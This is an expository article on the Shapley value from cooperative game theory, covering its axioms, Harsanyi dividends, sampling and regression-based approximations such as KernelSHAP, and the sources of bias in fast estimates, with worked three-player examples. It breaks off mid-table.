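# Fast approximation of the Shapley value and the bias it introduces

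## The Shapley value, its cost, and the ways a fast estimate can err

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the worth of a joint result among the players who produced it. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how their members might share the proceeds. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in *A value for n-person games* (1953, online edition 2009), which derives it from three axioms. The players can be people, hospitals that pool kidney donors, political parties, aircraft that use the same runway, or the input features of a statistical model. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) surveys uses that range from choosing features to valuing training data.

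Computing the Shapley value exactly generally requires the worth of every possible subset of the players, and each added player doubles the number of subsets. Most people who use the Shapley value on more than a few dozen players therefore estimate it. More computation reduces some errors in these estimates but has no effect on others.

### A three-player game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function, v, which assigns a worth to each coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty one and the full one, so there are 2^n coalitions. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in worth when the player joins it. Shapley (1967) points out in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* that expressing a coalition's worth as a single number assumes the players measure their gains on the same scale and can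 transfer them freely within the coalition.

Here is a game with three players, A, B and C:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

A and B produce far more together than apart. C produces nothing alone and adds nothing to A or B individually, but raises the pair's total from 12 to 15. A adds 4 to the empty coalition, 10 to B, and 13 to B and C together. None of these marginal contributions is an obvious measure of how much of the 15 A should get.

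Shapley's solution is to average. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each receives the change in worth at the moment of entry. The Shapley value of a player is the average of that payment over all n! orders, or in Shapley's words the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random":

$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\right]$$

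where π runs over the joining orders and P_i^π is the set of players who come before i in the order π. Three players have six orders.

| Joining order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 1 |

So A gets 8, B gets 6 and C gets 1. The table contains repeats. A receives 13 in both of the orders that put A last, because only the set of earlier players matters and not their sequence. Collecting the orders that share the same set S of earlier players gives the form of the formula that most of the literature uses:

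$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and s is the number of players in S. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. With three players, it equals 1/3 when S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 when S has one. A's share is then 4/3 + 10/6 + 4/6 + 13/3 = 8, as before.

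### Why this average and no other

Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley value. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, which is 15 in the example. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player whose arrival never changes any coalition's worth. (C is nearly such a player, but it adds 3 to AB.) Linearity requires that each player's share in the sum of two games equal the sum of that player's shares in the two, and that multiplying every worth by a constant multiply every share by the same constant. Shapley's original list has three axioms only because one of them covers both efficiency and the null-player axiom.

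Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, restates Shapley's theorem that exactly one rule satisfies all four. Many approximation methods use the same idea as its proof. In the elementary game for a non-empty coalition T, every coalition that contains all of T is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Players outside T are null players and get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, which sum to 1 by efficiency. Each member therefore gets 1/|T|. Every game is a unique weighted sum of these elementary games, one for each of the 2^n − 1 non-empty coalitions, so linearity determines every player's share in every game.

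The weights in that sum are the interaction terms of the game. Economists call them Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi. An interaction term is the part of a coalition's worth that none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

$$\Delta(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}\Delta(T)$$

In the example, A has a term of 4 and B a term of 2, their worths alone. The pair AB is worth 12, of which 6 is already accounted for, so its term is 6. AC and BC have terms of zero. The full coalition has 15 − 4 − 2 − 6 = 3. As Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, show from the axioms, the members of each coalition split its term equally:

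$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\Delta(S)}{|S|}$$

A thus gets 4 + 6/2 + 3/3 = 8, B gets 2 + 6/2 + 3/3 = 6, and C gets 3/3 = 1. Averaging over joining orders always gives the same shares as splitting the interaction terms, but the second method often makes it easier to see where an approximation will go wrong. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) traces the equal split to a 1963 paper by Harsanyi and includes it in a larger family of rules that also let a coalition's members divide its term unequally. Every rule in that family satisfies efficiency, so shares can add up to the correct total and still differ from the Shapley value.

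Feys considers the null-player axiom arguably too strong in some settings, since a member of a society who cannot contribute may still have a claim on what the society produces. If a null player instead receives a fraction ε of the average payoff, this condition and the other three axioms still determine a single rule, a weighted average of the Shapley value (weight 1 − ε) and an equal division (weight ε). At ε = 1/2, the three players would get 6.5, 5.5 and 3.

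Because the Shapley value is linear, using an approximate game in place of v produces an error in the shares that is exactly the Shapley value of the error in the worths. Overstating the worth of ABC by 3 raises every player's share by 1. Overstating the worth of AB by 3 instead raises the shares of A and B by 0.5 each and lowers C's by 1. An error in one coalition's worth therefore also changes the shares of players outside it, in the opposite direction.

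### The cost of an exact answer

Grouping the joining orders by which players join before a given player cuts the number of terms for that player from n! to 2^(n−1). Illés and Kerényi (2019), in *Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling*, note that this does not help when n is large. Ten players form 1,024 coalitions, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that the general problem is NP-hard. This means that no algorithm can solve every game in polynomial time unless P = NP.

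Each coalition is often slow to evaluate, which makes the number of coalitions matter more. One example from Czarnecki and colleagues is a kidney exchange in which the players are hospitals and a coalition's worth is the number of exchanges its members can carry out together. Computing that number requires finding the best way to match donors and patients, separately for each group of hospitals. In machine learning, Rozemberczki and colleagues observe, one evaluation can mean training a model. If the players are training examples, v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on S alone. At one minute per evaluation, evaluating every coalition would take about two years for twenty players and about two thousand years for thirty.

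Some games have exact Shapley values that are quick to compute because their worths follow a pattern. The standard example is the airport game, in which aircraft of different sizes share the cost of a runway and a coalition's cost is that of the longest runway any member needs. Suppose four aircraft need runways costing 8, 11, 13 and 18. All four share the first 8, paying 2 each. The three larger aircraft share the next 3, paying 1 each, the two largest share the next 2, paying 1 each, and the largest pays the last 5 alone. The resulting charges of 2, 3, 4 and 9 are the exact Shapley values. Linearity allows each section of runway to be treated separately, and symmetry and the null-player axiom ensure that its cost is split equally among only the aircraft that use it. This calculation uses the four runway costs, while the general formula would use the worths of all sixteen coalitions.

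Shapley's paper of 1967 has another such case, a landlord whose field yields a crop f(k) when k peasants work it. The landlord is equally likely to arrive at any position in the order, so the landlord's share is the average of f(0), f(1), …, f(n − 1), and the peasants split the rest evenly. In a weighted vote, a coalition's worth depends only on its total number of votes, so one can count coalitions by size and total without listing them. *Values of Large Games, VI* (Mann and Shapley, 1962) computed exact values for the United States Electoral College, a game with 51 players and more than two quadrillion coalitions. *Linearly representable games and pseudo-polynomial calculation of the Shapley value* (Illés, 2022) extended such results to a class of games that n parameters can describe, including voting, airport and bankruptcy games. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that it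 is polynomial in the magnitude of the numbers that define the game, so it stays manageable while those numbers are modest.

Tree-based prediction models also have usable structure of this kind. A neural network or a hospital network usually has no structure we can exploit, so we can only evaluate the worth of one coalition at a time. The problem is then to estimate the Shapley value as well as possible from a limited number of coalition evaluations, called the budget, m.

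### Sampling joining orders

The Shapley value is an average over joining orders, so one can estimate it from a random sample of orders. Mann and Shapley did this for the Electoral College before they found the exact method. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009) developed it for cooperative games in general. The method draws an order at random, starts from the empty coalition, adds the players one by one, and evaluates v after each arrival. Each player receives the change in v when they join. A player's estimated value is the average of what they receive over K orders.

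Each order requires n − 1 new evaluations, since the worths of the empty and full coalitions are computed only once. Chen and colleagues point out that walking through a whole order takes half as many evaluations as sampling each marginal contribution separately, because each worth along the way is used in the marginal contributions of both the player who has just joined and the player who joins next. The marginal contributions within an order always sum to the worth of the full coalition minus that of the empty one, so the estimate satisfies efficiency even at K = 1.

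The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the Shapley value for any game and any K. This follows directly from the definition and makes the method the natural baseline for faster ones.

The estimate from a single run can still be far from the true value. In the three-player game, one random order gives A either 4, 10 or 13, never its Shapley value of 8. The standard deviation of that amount is √17, or about 4.1. Averaging K independent orders divides it by √K, which leaves 0.41 after a hundred orders and 0.041 after ten thousand. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Illés and Kerényi measured this effect in a 51-player voting game. The spread of their estimate for the largest player was 0.00086 with about 100,000 orders and 0.00029 with about a million. Using ten times as many orders thus reduced the spread by a factor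 of 3.0, close to the predicted √10 ≈ 3.2.

How many orders are enough depends on how much a player's marginal contributions vary. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the error bound of Castro and colleagues holds only in the limit of an infinite sample, and derived bounds for finite ones. If a player's marginal contributions span a range r, the estimate lies within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ once

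$$K\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A's contributions run from 4 to 13, so r = 9, and getting within 0.5 with 95 per cent probability takes 598 orders. That is absurd for a game with only six orders. But the formula does not depend on n, so the same 598 orders would be enough for a player in a 50-player game whose contributions have the same range. This would require about 29,000 evaluations, compared with 10^15 for the exact method. However, one has to know r, or at least an upper bound on it, and in many games r grows with the number of players.

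Actual budgets can be much smaller. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), which assigns credit to the channels at each position of a model's input, uses at most ten orders per position. The paper correctly proves that its estimate is unbiased, but with ten orders, the estimate of A's share of 8 would have a standard error of 1.3.

### Four kinds of error

Estimating the Shapley value from sampled joining orders produces only random error. Other methods reduce that error or the number of evaluations, but they usually introduce another kind of error.

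Variance is the spread of an estimate over repeated random samples. For example, A's payment is 4 in one order and 13 in another. Variance is the easiest error to notice, because running the method twice gives two different answers. More samples shrink the spread toward zero, but only at the square-root rate.

Estimator bias is the gap between the average estimate at a fixed budget and the true Shapley value. The three-player game, for example, has six coalitions between the empty one and the full one. A deliberately crude method evaluates three of them at random, enters zero for the other three, and applies the exact formula. Its estimates average 6.5, 5.5 and 3, while the true values are 8, 6 and 1. On average, the resulting game is half the true game plus half a game in which only the full coalition is worth anything. The second game divides the full coalition's value of 15 equally among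 the players, so the bias is toward equal shares. The bias is a third as large when five of the six coalitions are evaluated, and zero when all six are.

A method is consistent if its estimate becomes exact once it has evaluated every coalition. For methods that may draw the same coalition repeatedly, the corresponding property is that the estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows without limit. Increasing the budget eventually removes the estimator bias of any consistent method, but consistency alone doesn't show how large the budget must be. Chen and colleagues describe SGD-Shapley, which adjusts the shares in small random steps, as consistent, but found that its bias was high compared with that of competing methods at the budgets they tried.

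KernelSHAP is a widely used method that fits a weighted regression to a sample of coalitions. Rozemberczki and colleagues describe it as consistent but not unbiased, while Chen and colleagues list it as free of bias. Chen and colleagues resolve most of this disagreement in a footnote. One version of KernelSHAP is provably unbiased, and the original is unbiased only in the limit, though it showed no visible bias in tests at moderate sample sizes. According to Rozemberczki and colleagues, the original also has much lower variance than the unbiased version.

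The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so a little bias can be worth accepting if it greatly reduces the variance. Guessing 5 for each player in the example has no variance, and its squared errors sum to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26. A single random joining order is unbiased and has an expected total of 36. Averaging over two orders halves that to 18, so the unbiased method has the lower expected error from two orders onward. Bias is most tolerable when very few evaluations are possible, and a fixed bias like this one becomes a greater disadvantage as the number of evaluations grows.

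Some methods fit a surrogate, a simpler function whose Shapley values are quick to compute, to sampled values of v. If the surrogate cannot represent v, an error called misspecification bias remains however many values are sampled. Suppose a surrogate has terms only for single players and pairs, and matches the three-player game on every coalition of one or two players. It reproduces the 4, the 2 and the 6 but omits the 3 that belongs to ABC, so it returns shares of 7, 5 and 0. In general, omitting an interaction term of size Δ among t players, with the other terms right, lowers each of those players' shares by Δ/t.

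A model that fits poorly can still give the right shares. For example, a regression with no interactions returns the Shapley value exactly under one particular weighting of the coalitions. When the shares are wrong, one can estimate the error and subtract it. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) proves that correcting a surrogate on samples held out from its fitting gives an unbiased estimate. The correction reintroduces some variance, which a larger sampling budget can reduce.

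Chen and colleagues list 24 methods for assigning credit to a model's features and mark each as free of bias, free of variance, both or neither. Only three are free of both, and each works for only one type of model. Their bias category includes both estimator bias and misspecification bias. But they measure each method's bias against the game it is meant to solve, and don't consider whether that is the wrong game.

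A method has a changed target when it computes, exactly or accurately, a quantity other than the Shapley value of the original game. If A and B count as a single player, for instance, C's share rises from 1 to 1.5, because the term of 3 is now split two ways instead of three. The 1.5 involves no randomness or approximation. Chen and colleagues give a practical example, a linear model that makes a prediction about a man from his height, weight and gender. Evaluating a coalition of features requires values for the absent ones, and zero is a common choice. The gender feature then receives a credit of 0 if the data code male as 0, but −10 if they code male as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model. Both credits are exact Shapley values for the same man and the same prediction, but they belong to different games.

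When a method replaces the original game v with a substitute, no amount of computation on the substitute removes the resulting error. The usual checks do not reveal it either, because repeated runs give similar estimates and evaluating every coalition of the substitute game confirms them. Detecting the error requires computing at least some of the worths in v, which is the computation the substitute was meant to avoid.

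## The Shapley value as a weighted linear regression

In an additive game, each player has a fixed amount, and every coalition is worth the sum of its members' amounts. This makes the total easy to divide, because a player adds the same amount to every coalition they join. Most games are not additive, but one can look for the additive game closest to a given game v and use its n amounts as the players' shares.

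Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau solved this problem in 1988, measuring closeness by a squared error whose weights depend on coalition size. Faigle and Grabisch (2016), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit them with solving it for all positive weights of this kind and showing that one choice of weights gives exactly the Shapley value.

### The theorem

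Let x_i be the amount for player i, and x(S) the sum of the amounts for the members of S. Suppose that v(∅) = 0. (If it isn't, subtract v(∅) from every worth first.) The regression chooses the amounts that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\neq N} w(|S|)\,\bigl[v(S)-x(S)\bigr]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N)$$

where a coalition of size s has the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

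The theorem states that the solution is x_i = φ_i(v) for every player and every game. The function w is called the Shapley kernel. Its formula divides by zero at s = 0 and s = n. These weights can be treated as infinite, which means the additive game must match v exactly on the empty and full coalitions. The other weights for ten players are as follows.

| Coalition size | 1 or 9 | 2 or 8 | 3 or 7 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
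|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions of that size | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 |
| Weight of each | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 |
| Total weight of that size | 1 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

A coalition of one player counts 70 times as much as a coalition of five. An equivalent form of the kernel makes the reason easier to see:

$$w(s)=\frac{1}{n\binom{n-2}{s-1}}$$

The binomial coefficient here is the number of coalitions of size s that contain one given player, i, but not another, j. Together, those coalitions have a weight of 1/n, whatever their size. A comparison between two players therefore gives every coalition size the same influence, much as a random joining order is equally likely to put a player in any position. (Faigle and Grabisch print the binomial coefficient itself as the weight, but the theorem requires its reciprocal.)

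### The proof

The best-fitting amounts and the Shapley values both sum to v(N). If the difference between the shares of every pair of players is also the same in both, the two sets of shares are identical. So we only need to compute this difference both ways for two arbitrary players, i and j.

In the regression, the misfit of coalition S is v(S) − x(S), its worth minus its fitted worth. Moving a small amount from j's share to i's raises x(S) for coalitions that contain i but not j, lowers it for coalitions that contain j but not i, and leaves it unchanged for all others. At the minimum, a small move in either direction cannot lower the squared error, so the weighted misfits must have the same sum over the first group of coalitions as over the second. Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues show in *Individual weighted excess and least square values* that this balance between players characterises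 the best fit for any weights that depend only on coalition size. They interpret a player's total weighted misfit as that player's dissatisfaction with the proposed shares, so the best fit makes all players equally dissatisfied.

This minimum is unique, because changing balanced shares by amounts d_i that sum to zero raises the error by the weighted sum of the squares d(S)², which is positive unless every d_i is zero.

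Each coalition that contains i but not j consists of i and some set T of other players. Replacing i with j leaves its size unchanged, and hence its weight. Writing t for the number of players in T, the balance condition becomes

$$\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} w(t+1)\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})-(x_i-x_j)\bigr]=0$$

T can have n − 1 different sizes, from 0 to n − 2, and the weights for each size sum to 1/n. All the weights together thus sum to (n − 1)/n, and solving for the difference gives

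$$x_i-x_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{t}}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

Now take the Shapley values. The worth v(T ∪ {i}) enters i's value when i joins T, with weight t!(n − t − 1)!/n!. It also enters j's value, with a minus sign, when j joins T ∪ {i}, with weight (t + 1)!(n − t − 2)!/n!. Subtracting j's value from i's adds these two weights:

$$\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!+(t+1)!\,(n-t-2)!}{n!}=\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}=\frac{1}{(n-1)\binom{n-2}{t}}$$

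The worth v(T ∪ {j}) gets the same weight with the opposite sign. Coalitions that contain both players, or neither, have equal weights in the two values and cancel in the difference. This difference equals the one from the regression, which completes the proof.

In the three-player game, the kernel equals 1/3 for single players and for pairs, so all six coalitions other than the empty and full ones have equal weight. The coalitions with A but not B are A and AC, worth 8 in total. Those with B but not A are B and BC, worth 4 in total. The formula halves the difference, so A gets 2 more than B. Similarly, A and AB are worth 4 + 12 = 16, while C and BC are worth 0 + 2 = 2, so A gets 7 more than C. Since the shares sum to 15, A gets 8, B gets 6 and C gets 1.

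| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Fitted worth | 8 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| Misfit | −4 | −4 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The misfits of the coalitions that contain A sum to −11, and the sums for B and C are the same. The squared misfits sum to 87. Moving 1 from A to C raises that sum to 91, and an equal division raises it to 139. With three players, the kernel's weights are all equal, so this example doesn't show what the kernel does. With four players, a coalition of two gets half the weight of a coalition of one.

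### Why a poor fit gives exact shares

The shares are exact even though this fit describes the game poorly. It gives the wrong value for all six coalitions it was not constrained to match. For example, it values AC at 9, when its worth is 4.

The reason is that the misfits form a game, whose worths are in the last row of the table. Every player's Shapley value in this game is zero. For example, A's marginal contributions are −4 to the empty coalition, 2 to B, −4 to C and 5 to BC, and their weighted average is −4/3 + 2/6 − 4/6 + 5/3 = 0. The original game is the sum of the fitted game and the misfit game, so by linearity the original and fitted games have the same Shapley values.

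Geometrically, the regression is a projection. A three-player game with v(∅) = 0 is a point in seven-dimensional space, with one dimension for each non-empty coalition, and the additive games form a three-dimensional subspace. The regression maps each game to a point in that subspace and leaves games already there unchanged. Faigle and Grabisch prove that a least-squares fit with linear constraints always depends linearly on v, so adding any multiple of the misfit game doesn't change the shares. If every misfit in the table were ten times as large, A alone would be worth −32 and AC −41, but the regression would still return 8, 6 and 1. The quality of the fit therefore doesn't indicate how accurate the shares are.

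These results depend on including every coalition. If we leave out BC and fit the same regression, with equal weights, to the other five, the shares become 5.5, 7.25 and 2.25. The constraint still makes them sum to 15, but A has lost 2.5 and the other two have gained 1.25 each. In an additive game, any five of the coalitions would fit perfectly and give the right shares. Here the misfits balance across players only when all six coalitions are present, so fitting the regression to a sample turns misfit into error in the shares. If the misfits were ten times as large, the errors from leaving out BC would also be ten times as large, and A would get −17.

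The identity by itself saves no evaluations, because the exact problem needs all 2^n worths. But the regression has only n unknowns, so one can try to solve it from far fewer worths. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes regression on such a sample as the exact solution of an approximate problem.

### How the identity reached machine learning

Machine learning researchers arrived at the kernel through LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME switches off some of the input features, records the model's output, and fits a linear function to the results. It gives more weight to inputs close to the original one, using a formula that its designers chose by intuition. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) found that such a regression returns Shapley values when its weights are given by the Shapley kernel.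 Unlike LIME's weights, these are symmetric, so a coalition with one feature counts as much as a coalition with all but one. For a decision tree with ten features, the two sets of weights gave opposite signs for the effects of some features.

The 2016 paper does not mention Charnes and colleagues. In a footnote to the longer version, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee write that they discovered an equivalent formulation in econometrics while preparing the manuscript. This version also introduced the name Kernel SHAP for the regression on sampled coalitions. The players in its game are features, and v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. The regression estimates all the features' shares from the same evaluations, whereas earlier sampling methods estimated each share separately. In Lundberg and Lee's tests, the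 regression needed fewer evaluations for similar accuracy.

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) examines two gaps in Lundberg and Lee's proofs. To handle the infinite weights, Lundberg and Lee give the empty and full coalitions a finite weight, solve the regression, and let the weight grow without limit. They assume without proof that the solutions converge to the solution of the constrained problem. Van Batenburg avoids the issue by imposing the constraints from the start, as the proof above does, and confirms the theorem. The second gap is more serious but doesn't affect the regression. Lundberg and Lee claim that their versions of efficiency, the null-player axiom and a monotonicity condition uniquely determine the Shapley value, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample showing that symmetry is also needed.

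Software can impose the constraints exactly by eliminating variables, as Lundberg and Lee recommend, or approximately by using a large finite weight. For a related regression, Jialai She (2025) suggests in *Beyond Additivity* that ten times the largest ordinary weight is often enough. In the three-player game, a weight of that size on ABC gives shares of 7.69, 5.69 and 0.69. The differences between players are still exact, but each share is 0.31 too low, so the total is only 14.06. A weight a thousand times the ordinary one reduces the shortfall to about 0.004 per player.

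### The dispute over additivity

The same paper by She raises the more basic objection that Shapley's framework "implicitly assumes" an additive game. On this view, the shares are distorted whenever the worths are far from additive. The proposed remedy, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, learns an increasing transformation T that makes the worths as close to additive as possible, and limits how many players can receive credit.

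This is not true of the Shapley value. The proof above holds for any v, and none of the four axioms restricts the kind of game. The terminology may have contributed to the confusion, because part of the linearity axiom is often called additivity. That axiom concerns the sum of two games, not the sum of players' amounts within one game. She cites Lundberg and Lee for the assumption, but their definition requires only the explanation to be additive. The model it explains can have any form.

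She accepts that the regression returns exact Shapley values, but adds a statistical model in which worths are independent and normally distributed around an additive sum. Under that model, departures from additivity would be noise, and a skewed or bounded measure of worth would violate the assumptions. But least squares does not need the model. The mean of a set of numbers minimises the squared distance to them, and this does not require the numbers to be equal. For example, A's share of 8 is the mean of 4, 4, 4, 10, 13 and 13.

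One of She's examples of a game that violates the assumption is winner-takes-all, in which a coalition is worth as much as its best member. This game has the same form as the airport game, so its Shapley values are easy to compute and interpret. Lundberg and Lee used a small case in a survey, in which three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and the group earns the highest score in dollars, $5. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. She's model would assign the men 5, 4 and 0, because its formula gives each player what that player is worth alone. Those amounts describe the men's abilities well, but they sum to 9, so they cannot be shares of the $5.

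The objection is partly right, because one number per player cannot show interactions. The three-player game has the same Shapley values as the additive game with amounts 8, 6 and 1. But C adds 1 to every coalition in the additive game, while in the original game it adds 3 to AB and nothing to any other coalition. Anyone who needs to know which players depend on each other therefore needs more information than the Shapley values.

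The shares also depend on the scale used to measure worth. Taking the square root of every worth in the example reduces C's part of the total from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent. The effects are much larger in She's example, a model of Boston house prices. Replacing the negative mean squared error with an exponential function of it made the distance to employment centres, previously a minor feature, the leading one, and gave several features negative shares. She's method returned nearly the same shares on both scales, which is an advantage when the scale is arbitrary, as it often is for measures of predictive accuracy. But each scale defines a different game, and the ordinary Shapley values were right for both.

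Another of She's tests is harder to interpret. In data on prostate cancer, the ordinary Shapley value gave seminal vesicle invasion more than 10 per cent of the total, and the new method gave it almost nothing. She considers the new method's result correct, partly because the variable has a p-value of 0.6 in a regression that includes all the others. But that p-value reflects only what the variable adds after all the others have been included. The Shapley value also counts what it adds when it is included earlier, which can be a lot if it overlaps with other variables.

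A transformation can also remove interactions that are real. In the three-player game, C is worth nothing alone, so a perfect additive fit to the transformed worths must give C zero. AB and ABC would then need the same transformed worth, although their actual worths are 12 and 15. No strictly increasing transformation allows this, but She's algorithm permits transformations with flat stretches, and one that is flat from 12 to 15 fits the game perfectly. If the worths are sums of money, the 3 that C adds to AB is real money, but this fit gives C no credit for it.

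## How the choice of coalition weights changes the answer

The regression's answer depends on the target weight p(S), which determines how much the misfit of coalition S counts in the squared error. The sampling probability q(S) determines how often a method draws S when it cannot evaluate every coalition. In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give each sampled coalition the weight p(S)/q(S), so doubling q(S) halves the weight S gets each time it is drawn. With this correction, the answer in the limit of a large sample is the same for every q that is positive wherever p is.

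Suppose a program for the three-player game draws each pair three times as often as each single player. The Shapley kernel gives all six coalitions the same target weight, so each draw of a pair should count a third as much as a draw of a single player. As the sample grows, the shares approach 8, 6 and 1 with this correction, and 8.5, 6.5 and 0 without it.

KernelSHAP, as Covert and Lee describe it, draws coalitions in proportion to the kernel and gives them equal weight in the fit, so the ratio of kernel weight to sampling probability, p/q, is constant. Weighting the drawn coalitions by the kernel again would in effect square it. With ten players, coalitions of one or nine players would then supply 84 per cent of the weight in any comparison between two players, instead of 22 per cent. Schemes such as leverage-score sampling change only the sampling distribution q, so they affect the variance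 of the estimate but not its target.

### Least-square values

The 8.5, 6.5 and 0 are the exact solution of a different regression. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998), in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*, studied all the values that result when a coalition of size s has some weight p_s and the shares must sum to v(N). Zhang and colleagues give the closed formula, which simplifies to

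$$\mathrm{LS}_i(v)=\frac{v(N)}{n}+\frac{a_i-\bar a}{c},\qquad a_i=\sum_{S\ni i,\;S\neq N}p_{|S|}\,v(S),\qquad c=\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}p_s\binom{n-2}{s-1}$$

where ā is the average of the a_i. Each player starts from an equal share and moves up or down depending on how the weighted worth of their coalitions compares with the average.

With weight 1 on single players and 3 on pairs, c is 1 + 3 = 4. A's coalitions give 4 + 3(12 + 4) = 52, B's give 2 + 3(12 + 2) = 44, and C's give 0 + 3(4 + 2) = 18. The average is 38, so A gets 5 + 14/4 = 8.5, B gets 5 + 6/4 = 6.5, and C gets 5 − 20/4 = 0. This calculation uses the true worth of every coalition, yet C loses all its credit. Other weights move C's share in either direction:

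| Weight on single players | Weight on pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 7 | −1 |

The interaction terms explain the pattern. All the weights in the table split the term of 3 that belongs to ABC equally. The differences come from the term of 6 that belongs to A and B, which should not affect C at all. In general, if two players have an interaction term Δ, each player outside the pair receives

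$$\frac{(1-2m)\,\Delta}{n}$$

where m is the average of (s − 1)/(n − 2) over coalition sizes, each size counting in proportion to its term in the sum c. The Shapley kernel has m = 1/2, so outsiders get nothing. Weights of 1 and 3 have m = 3/4, which costs C exactly 1. Too much weight on large coalitions therefore takes credit from players outside a positive interaction, and too much weight on small ones gives them credit they have not earned.

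The formula also shows that every choice of weights gives the right shares in an additive game. If sizes s and n − s get equal weight, m is 1/2 and pairwise interactions cause no error either, though interactions among three or more players still can.

Least-square values satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Only the Shapley value satisfies these three axioms and the null-player axiom, so every other least-square value violates the null-player axiom in some game. For example, if ABC were worth 12 instead of 15, C would contribute nothing to any coalition. Weights of 1 and 3 would then give A, B and C shares of 7.5, 5.5 and −1, although the null-player axiom requires C's share to be 0.

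Ruiz and colleagues stated that the solution is unique for any weights, but Faigle and Grabisch point out that this claim is too general. Some weights can be zero or negative and the solution is still unique, as long as c stays positive. With three players, weights of 1 and −1 make c zero, and the formula is undefined.

### Values that give up efficiency

One can also drop the constraint that the shares sum to v(N), and fit a constant plus an amount for each player to all eight coalitions with equal weights. The players' amounts are then 7.75, 5.75 and 0.75, which are the Banzhaf values of the game and sum to 14.25. Faigle and Grabisch credit Hammer and Holzman with the result that this fit gives the Banzhaf values. The fit no longer has to match the full coalition, and gives it a value of 12 instead of 15.

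The Banzhaf value is a semivalue. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a semivalue as an average in two steps: first over a player's marginal contributions to coalitions of each size, then over the sizes, with a chosen probability for each. In the three-player game, the first step gives:

| Number of players already present | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds on average | 4 | 7 | 13 |
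| B adds on average | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| C adds on average | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Shapley value gives each column a probability of 1/3. All semivalues satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but only the Shapley value is also efficient.

The main alternatives differ in how they form a coalition for a player to join. Suppose each other player is present with probability t, independently of the rest. Setting t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and any other fixed t gives a weighted Banzhaf value. If t is itself random, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the result is the Shapley value. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, draw t from a beta distribution, which gives coalitions of size s the total probability

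$$\binom{n-1}{s}\frac{B(s+\beta,\;n-1-s+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value, a larger α favours small coalitions, and a larger β favours large ones.

| Value | Probability of 0, 1, 2 present | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
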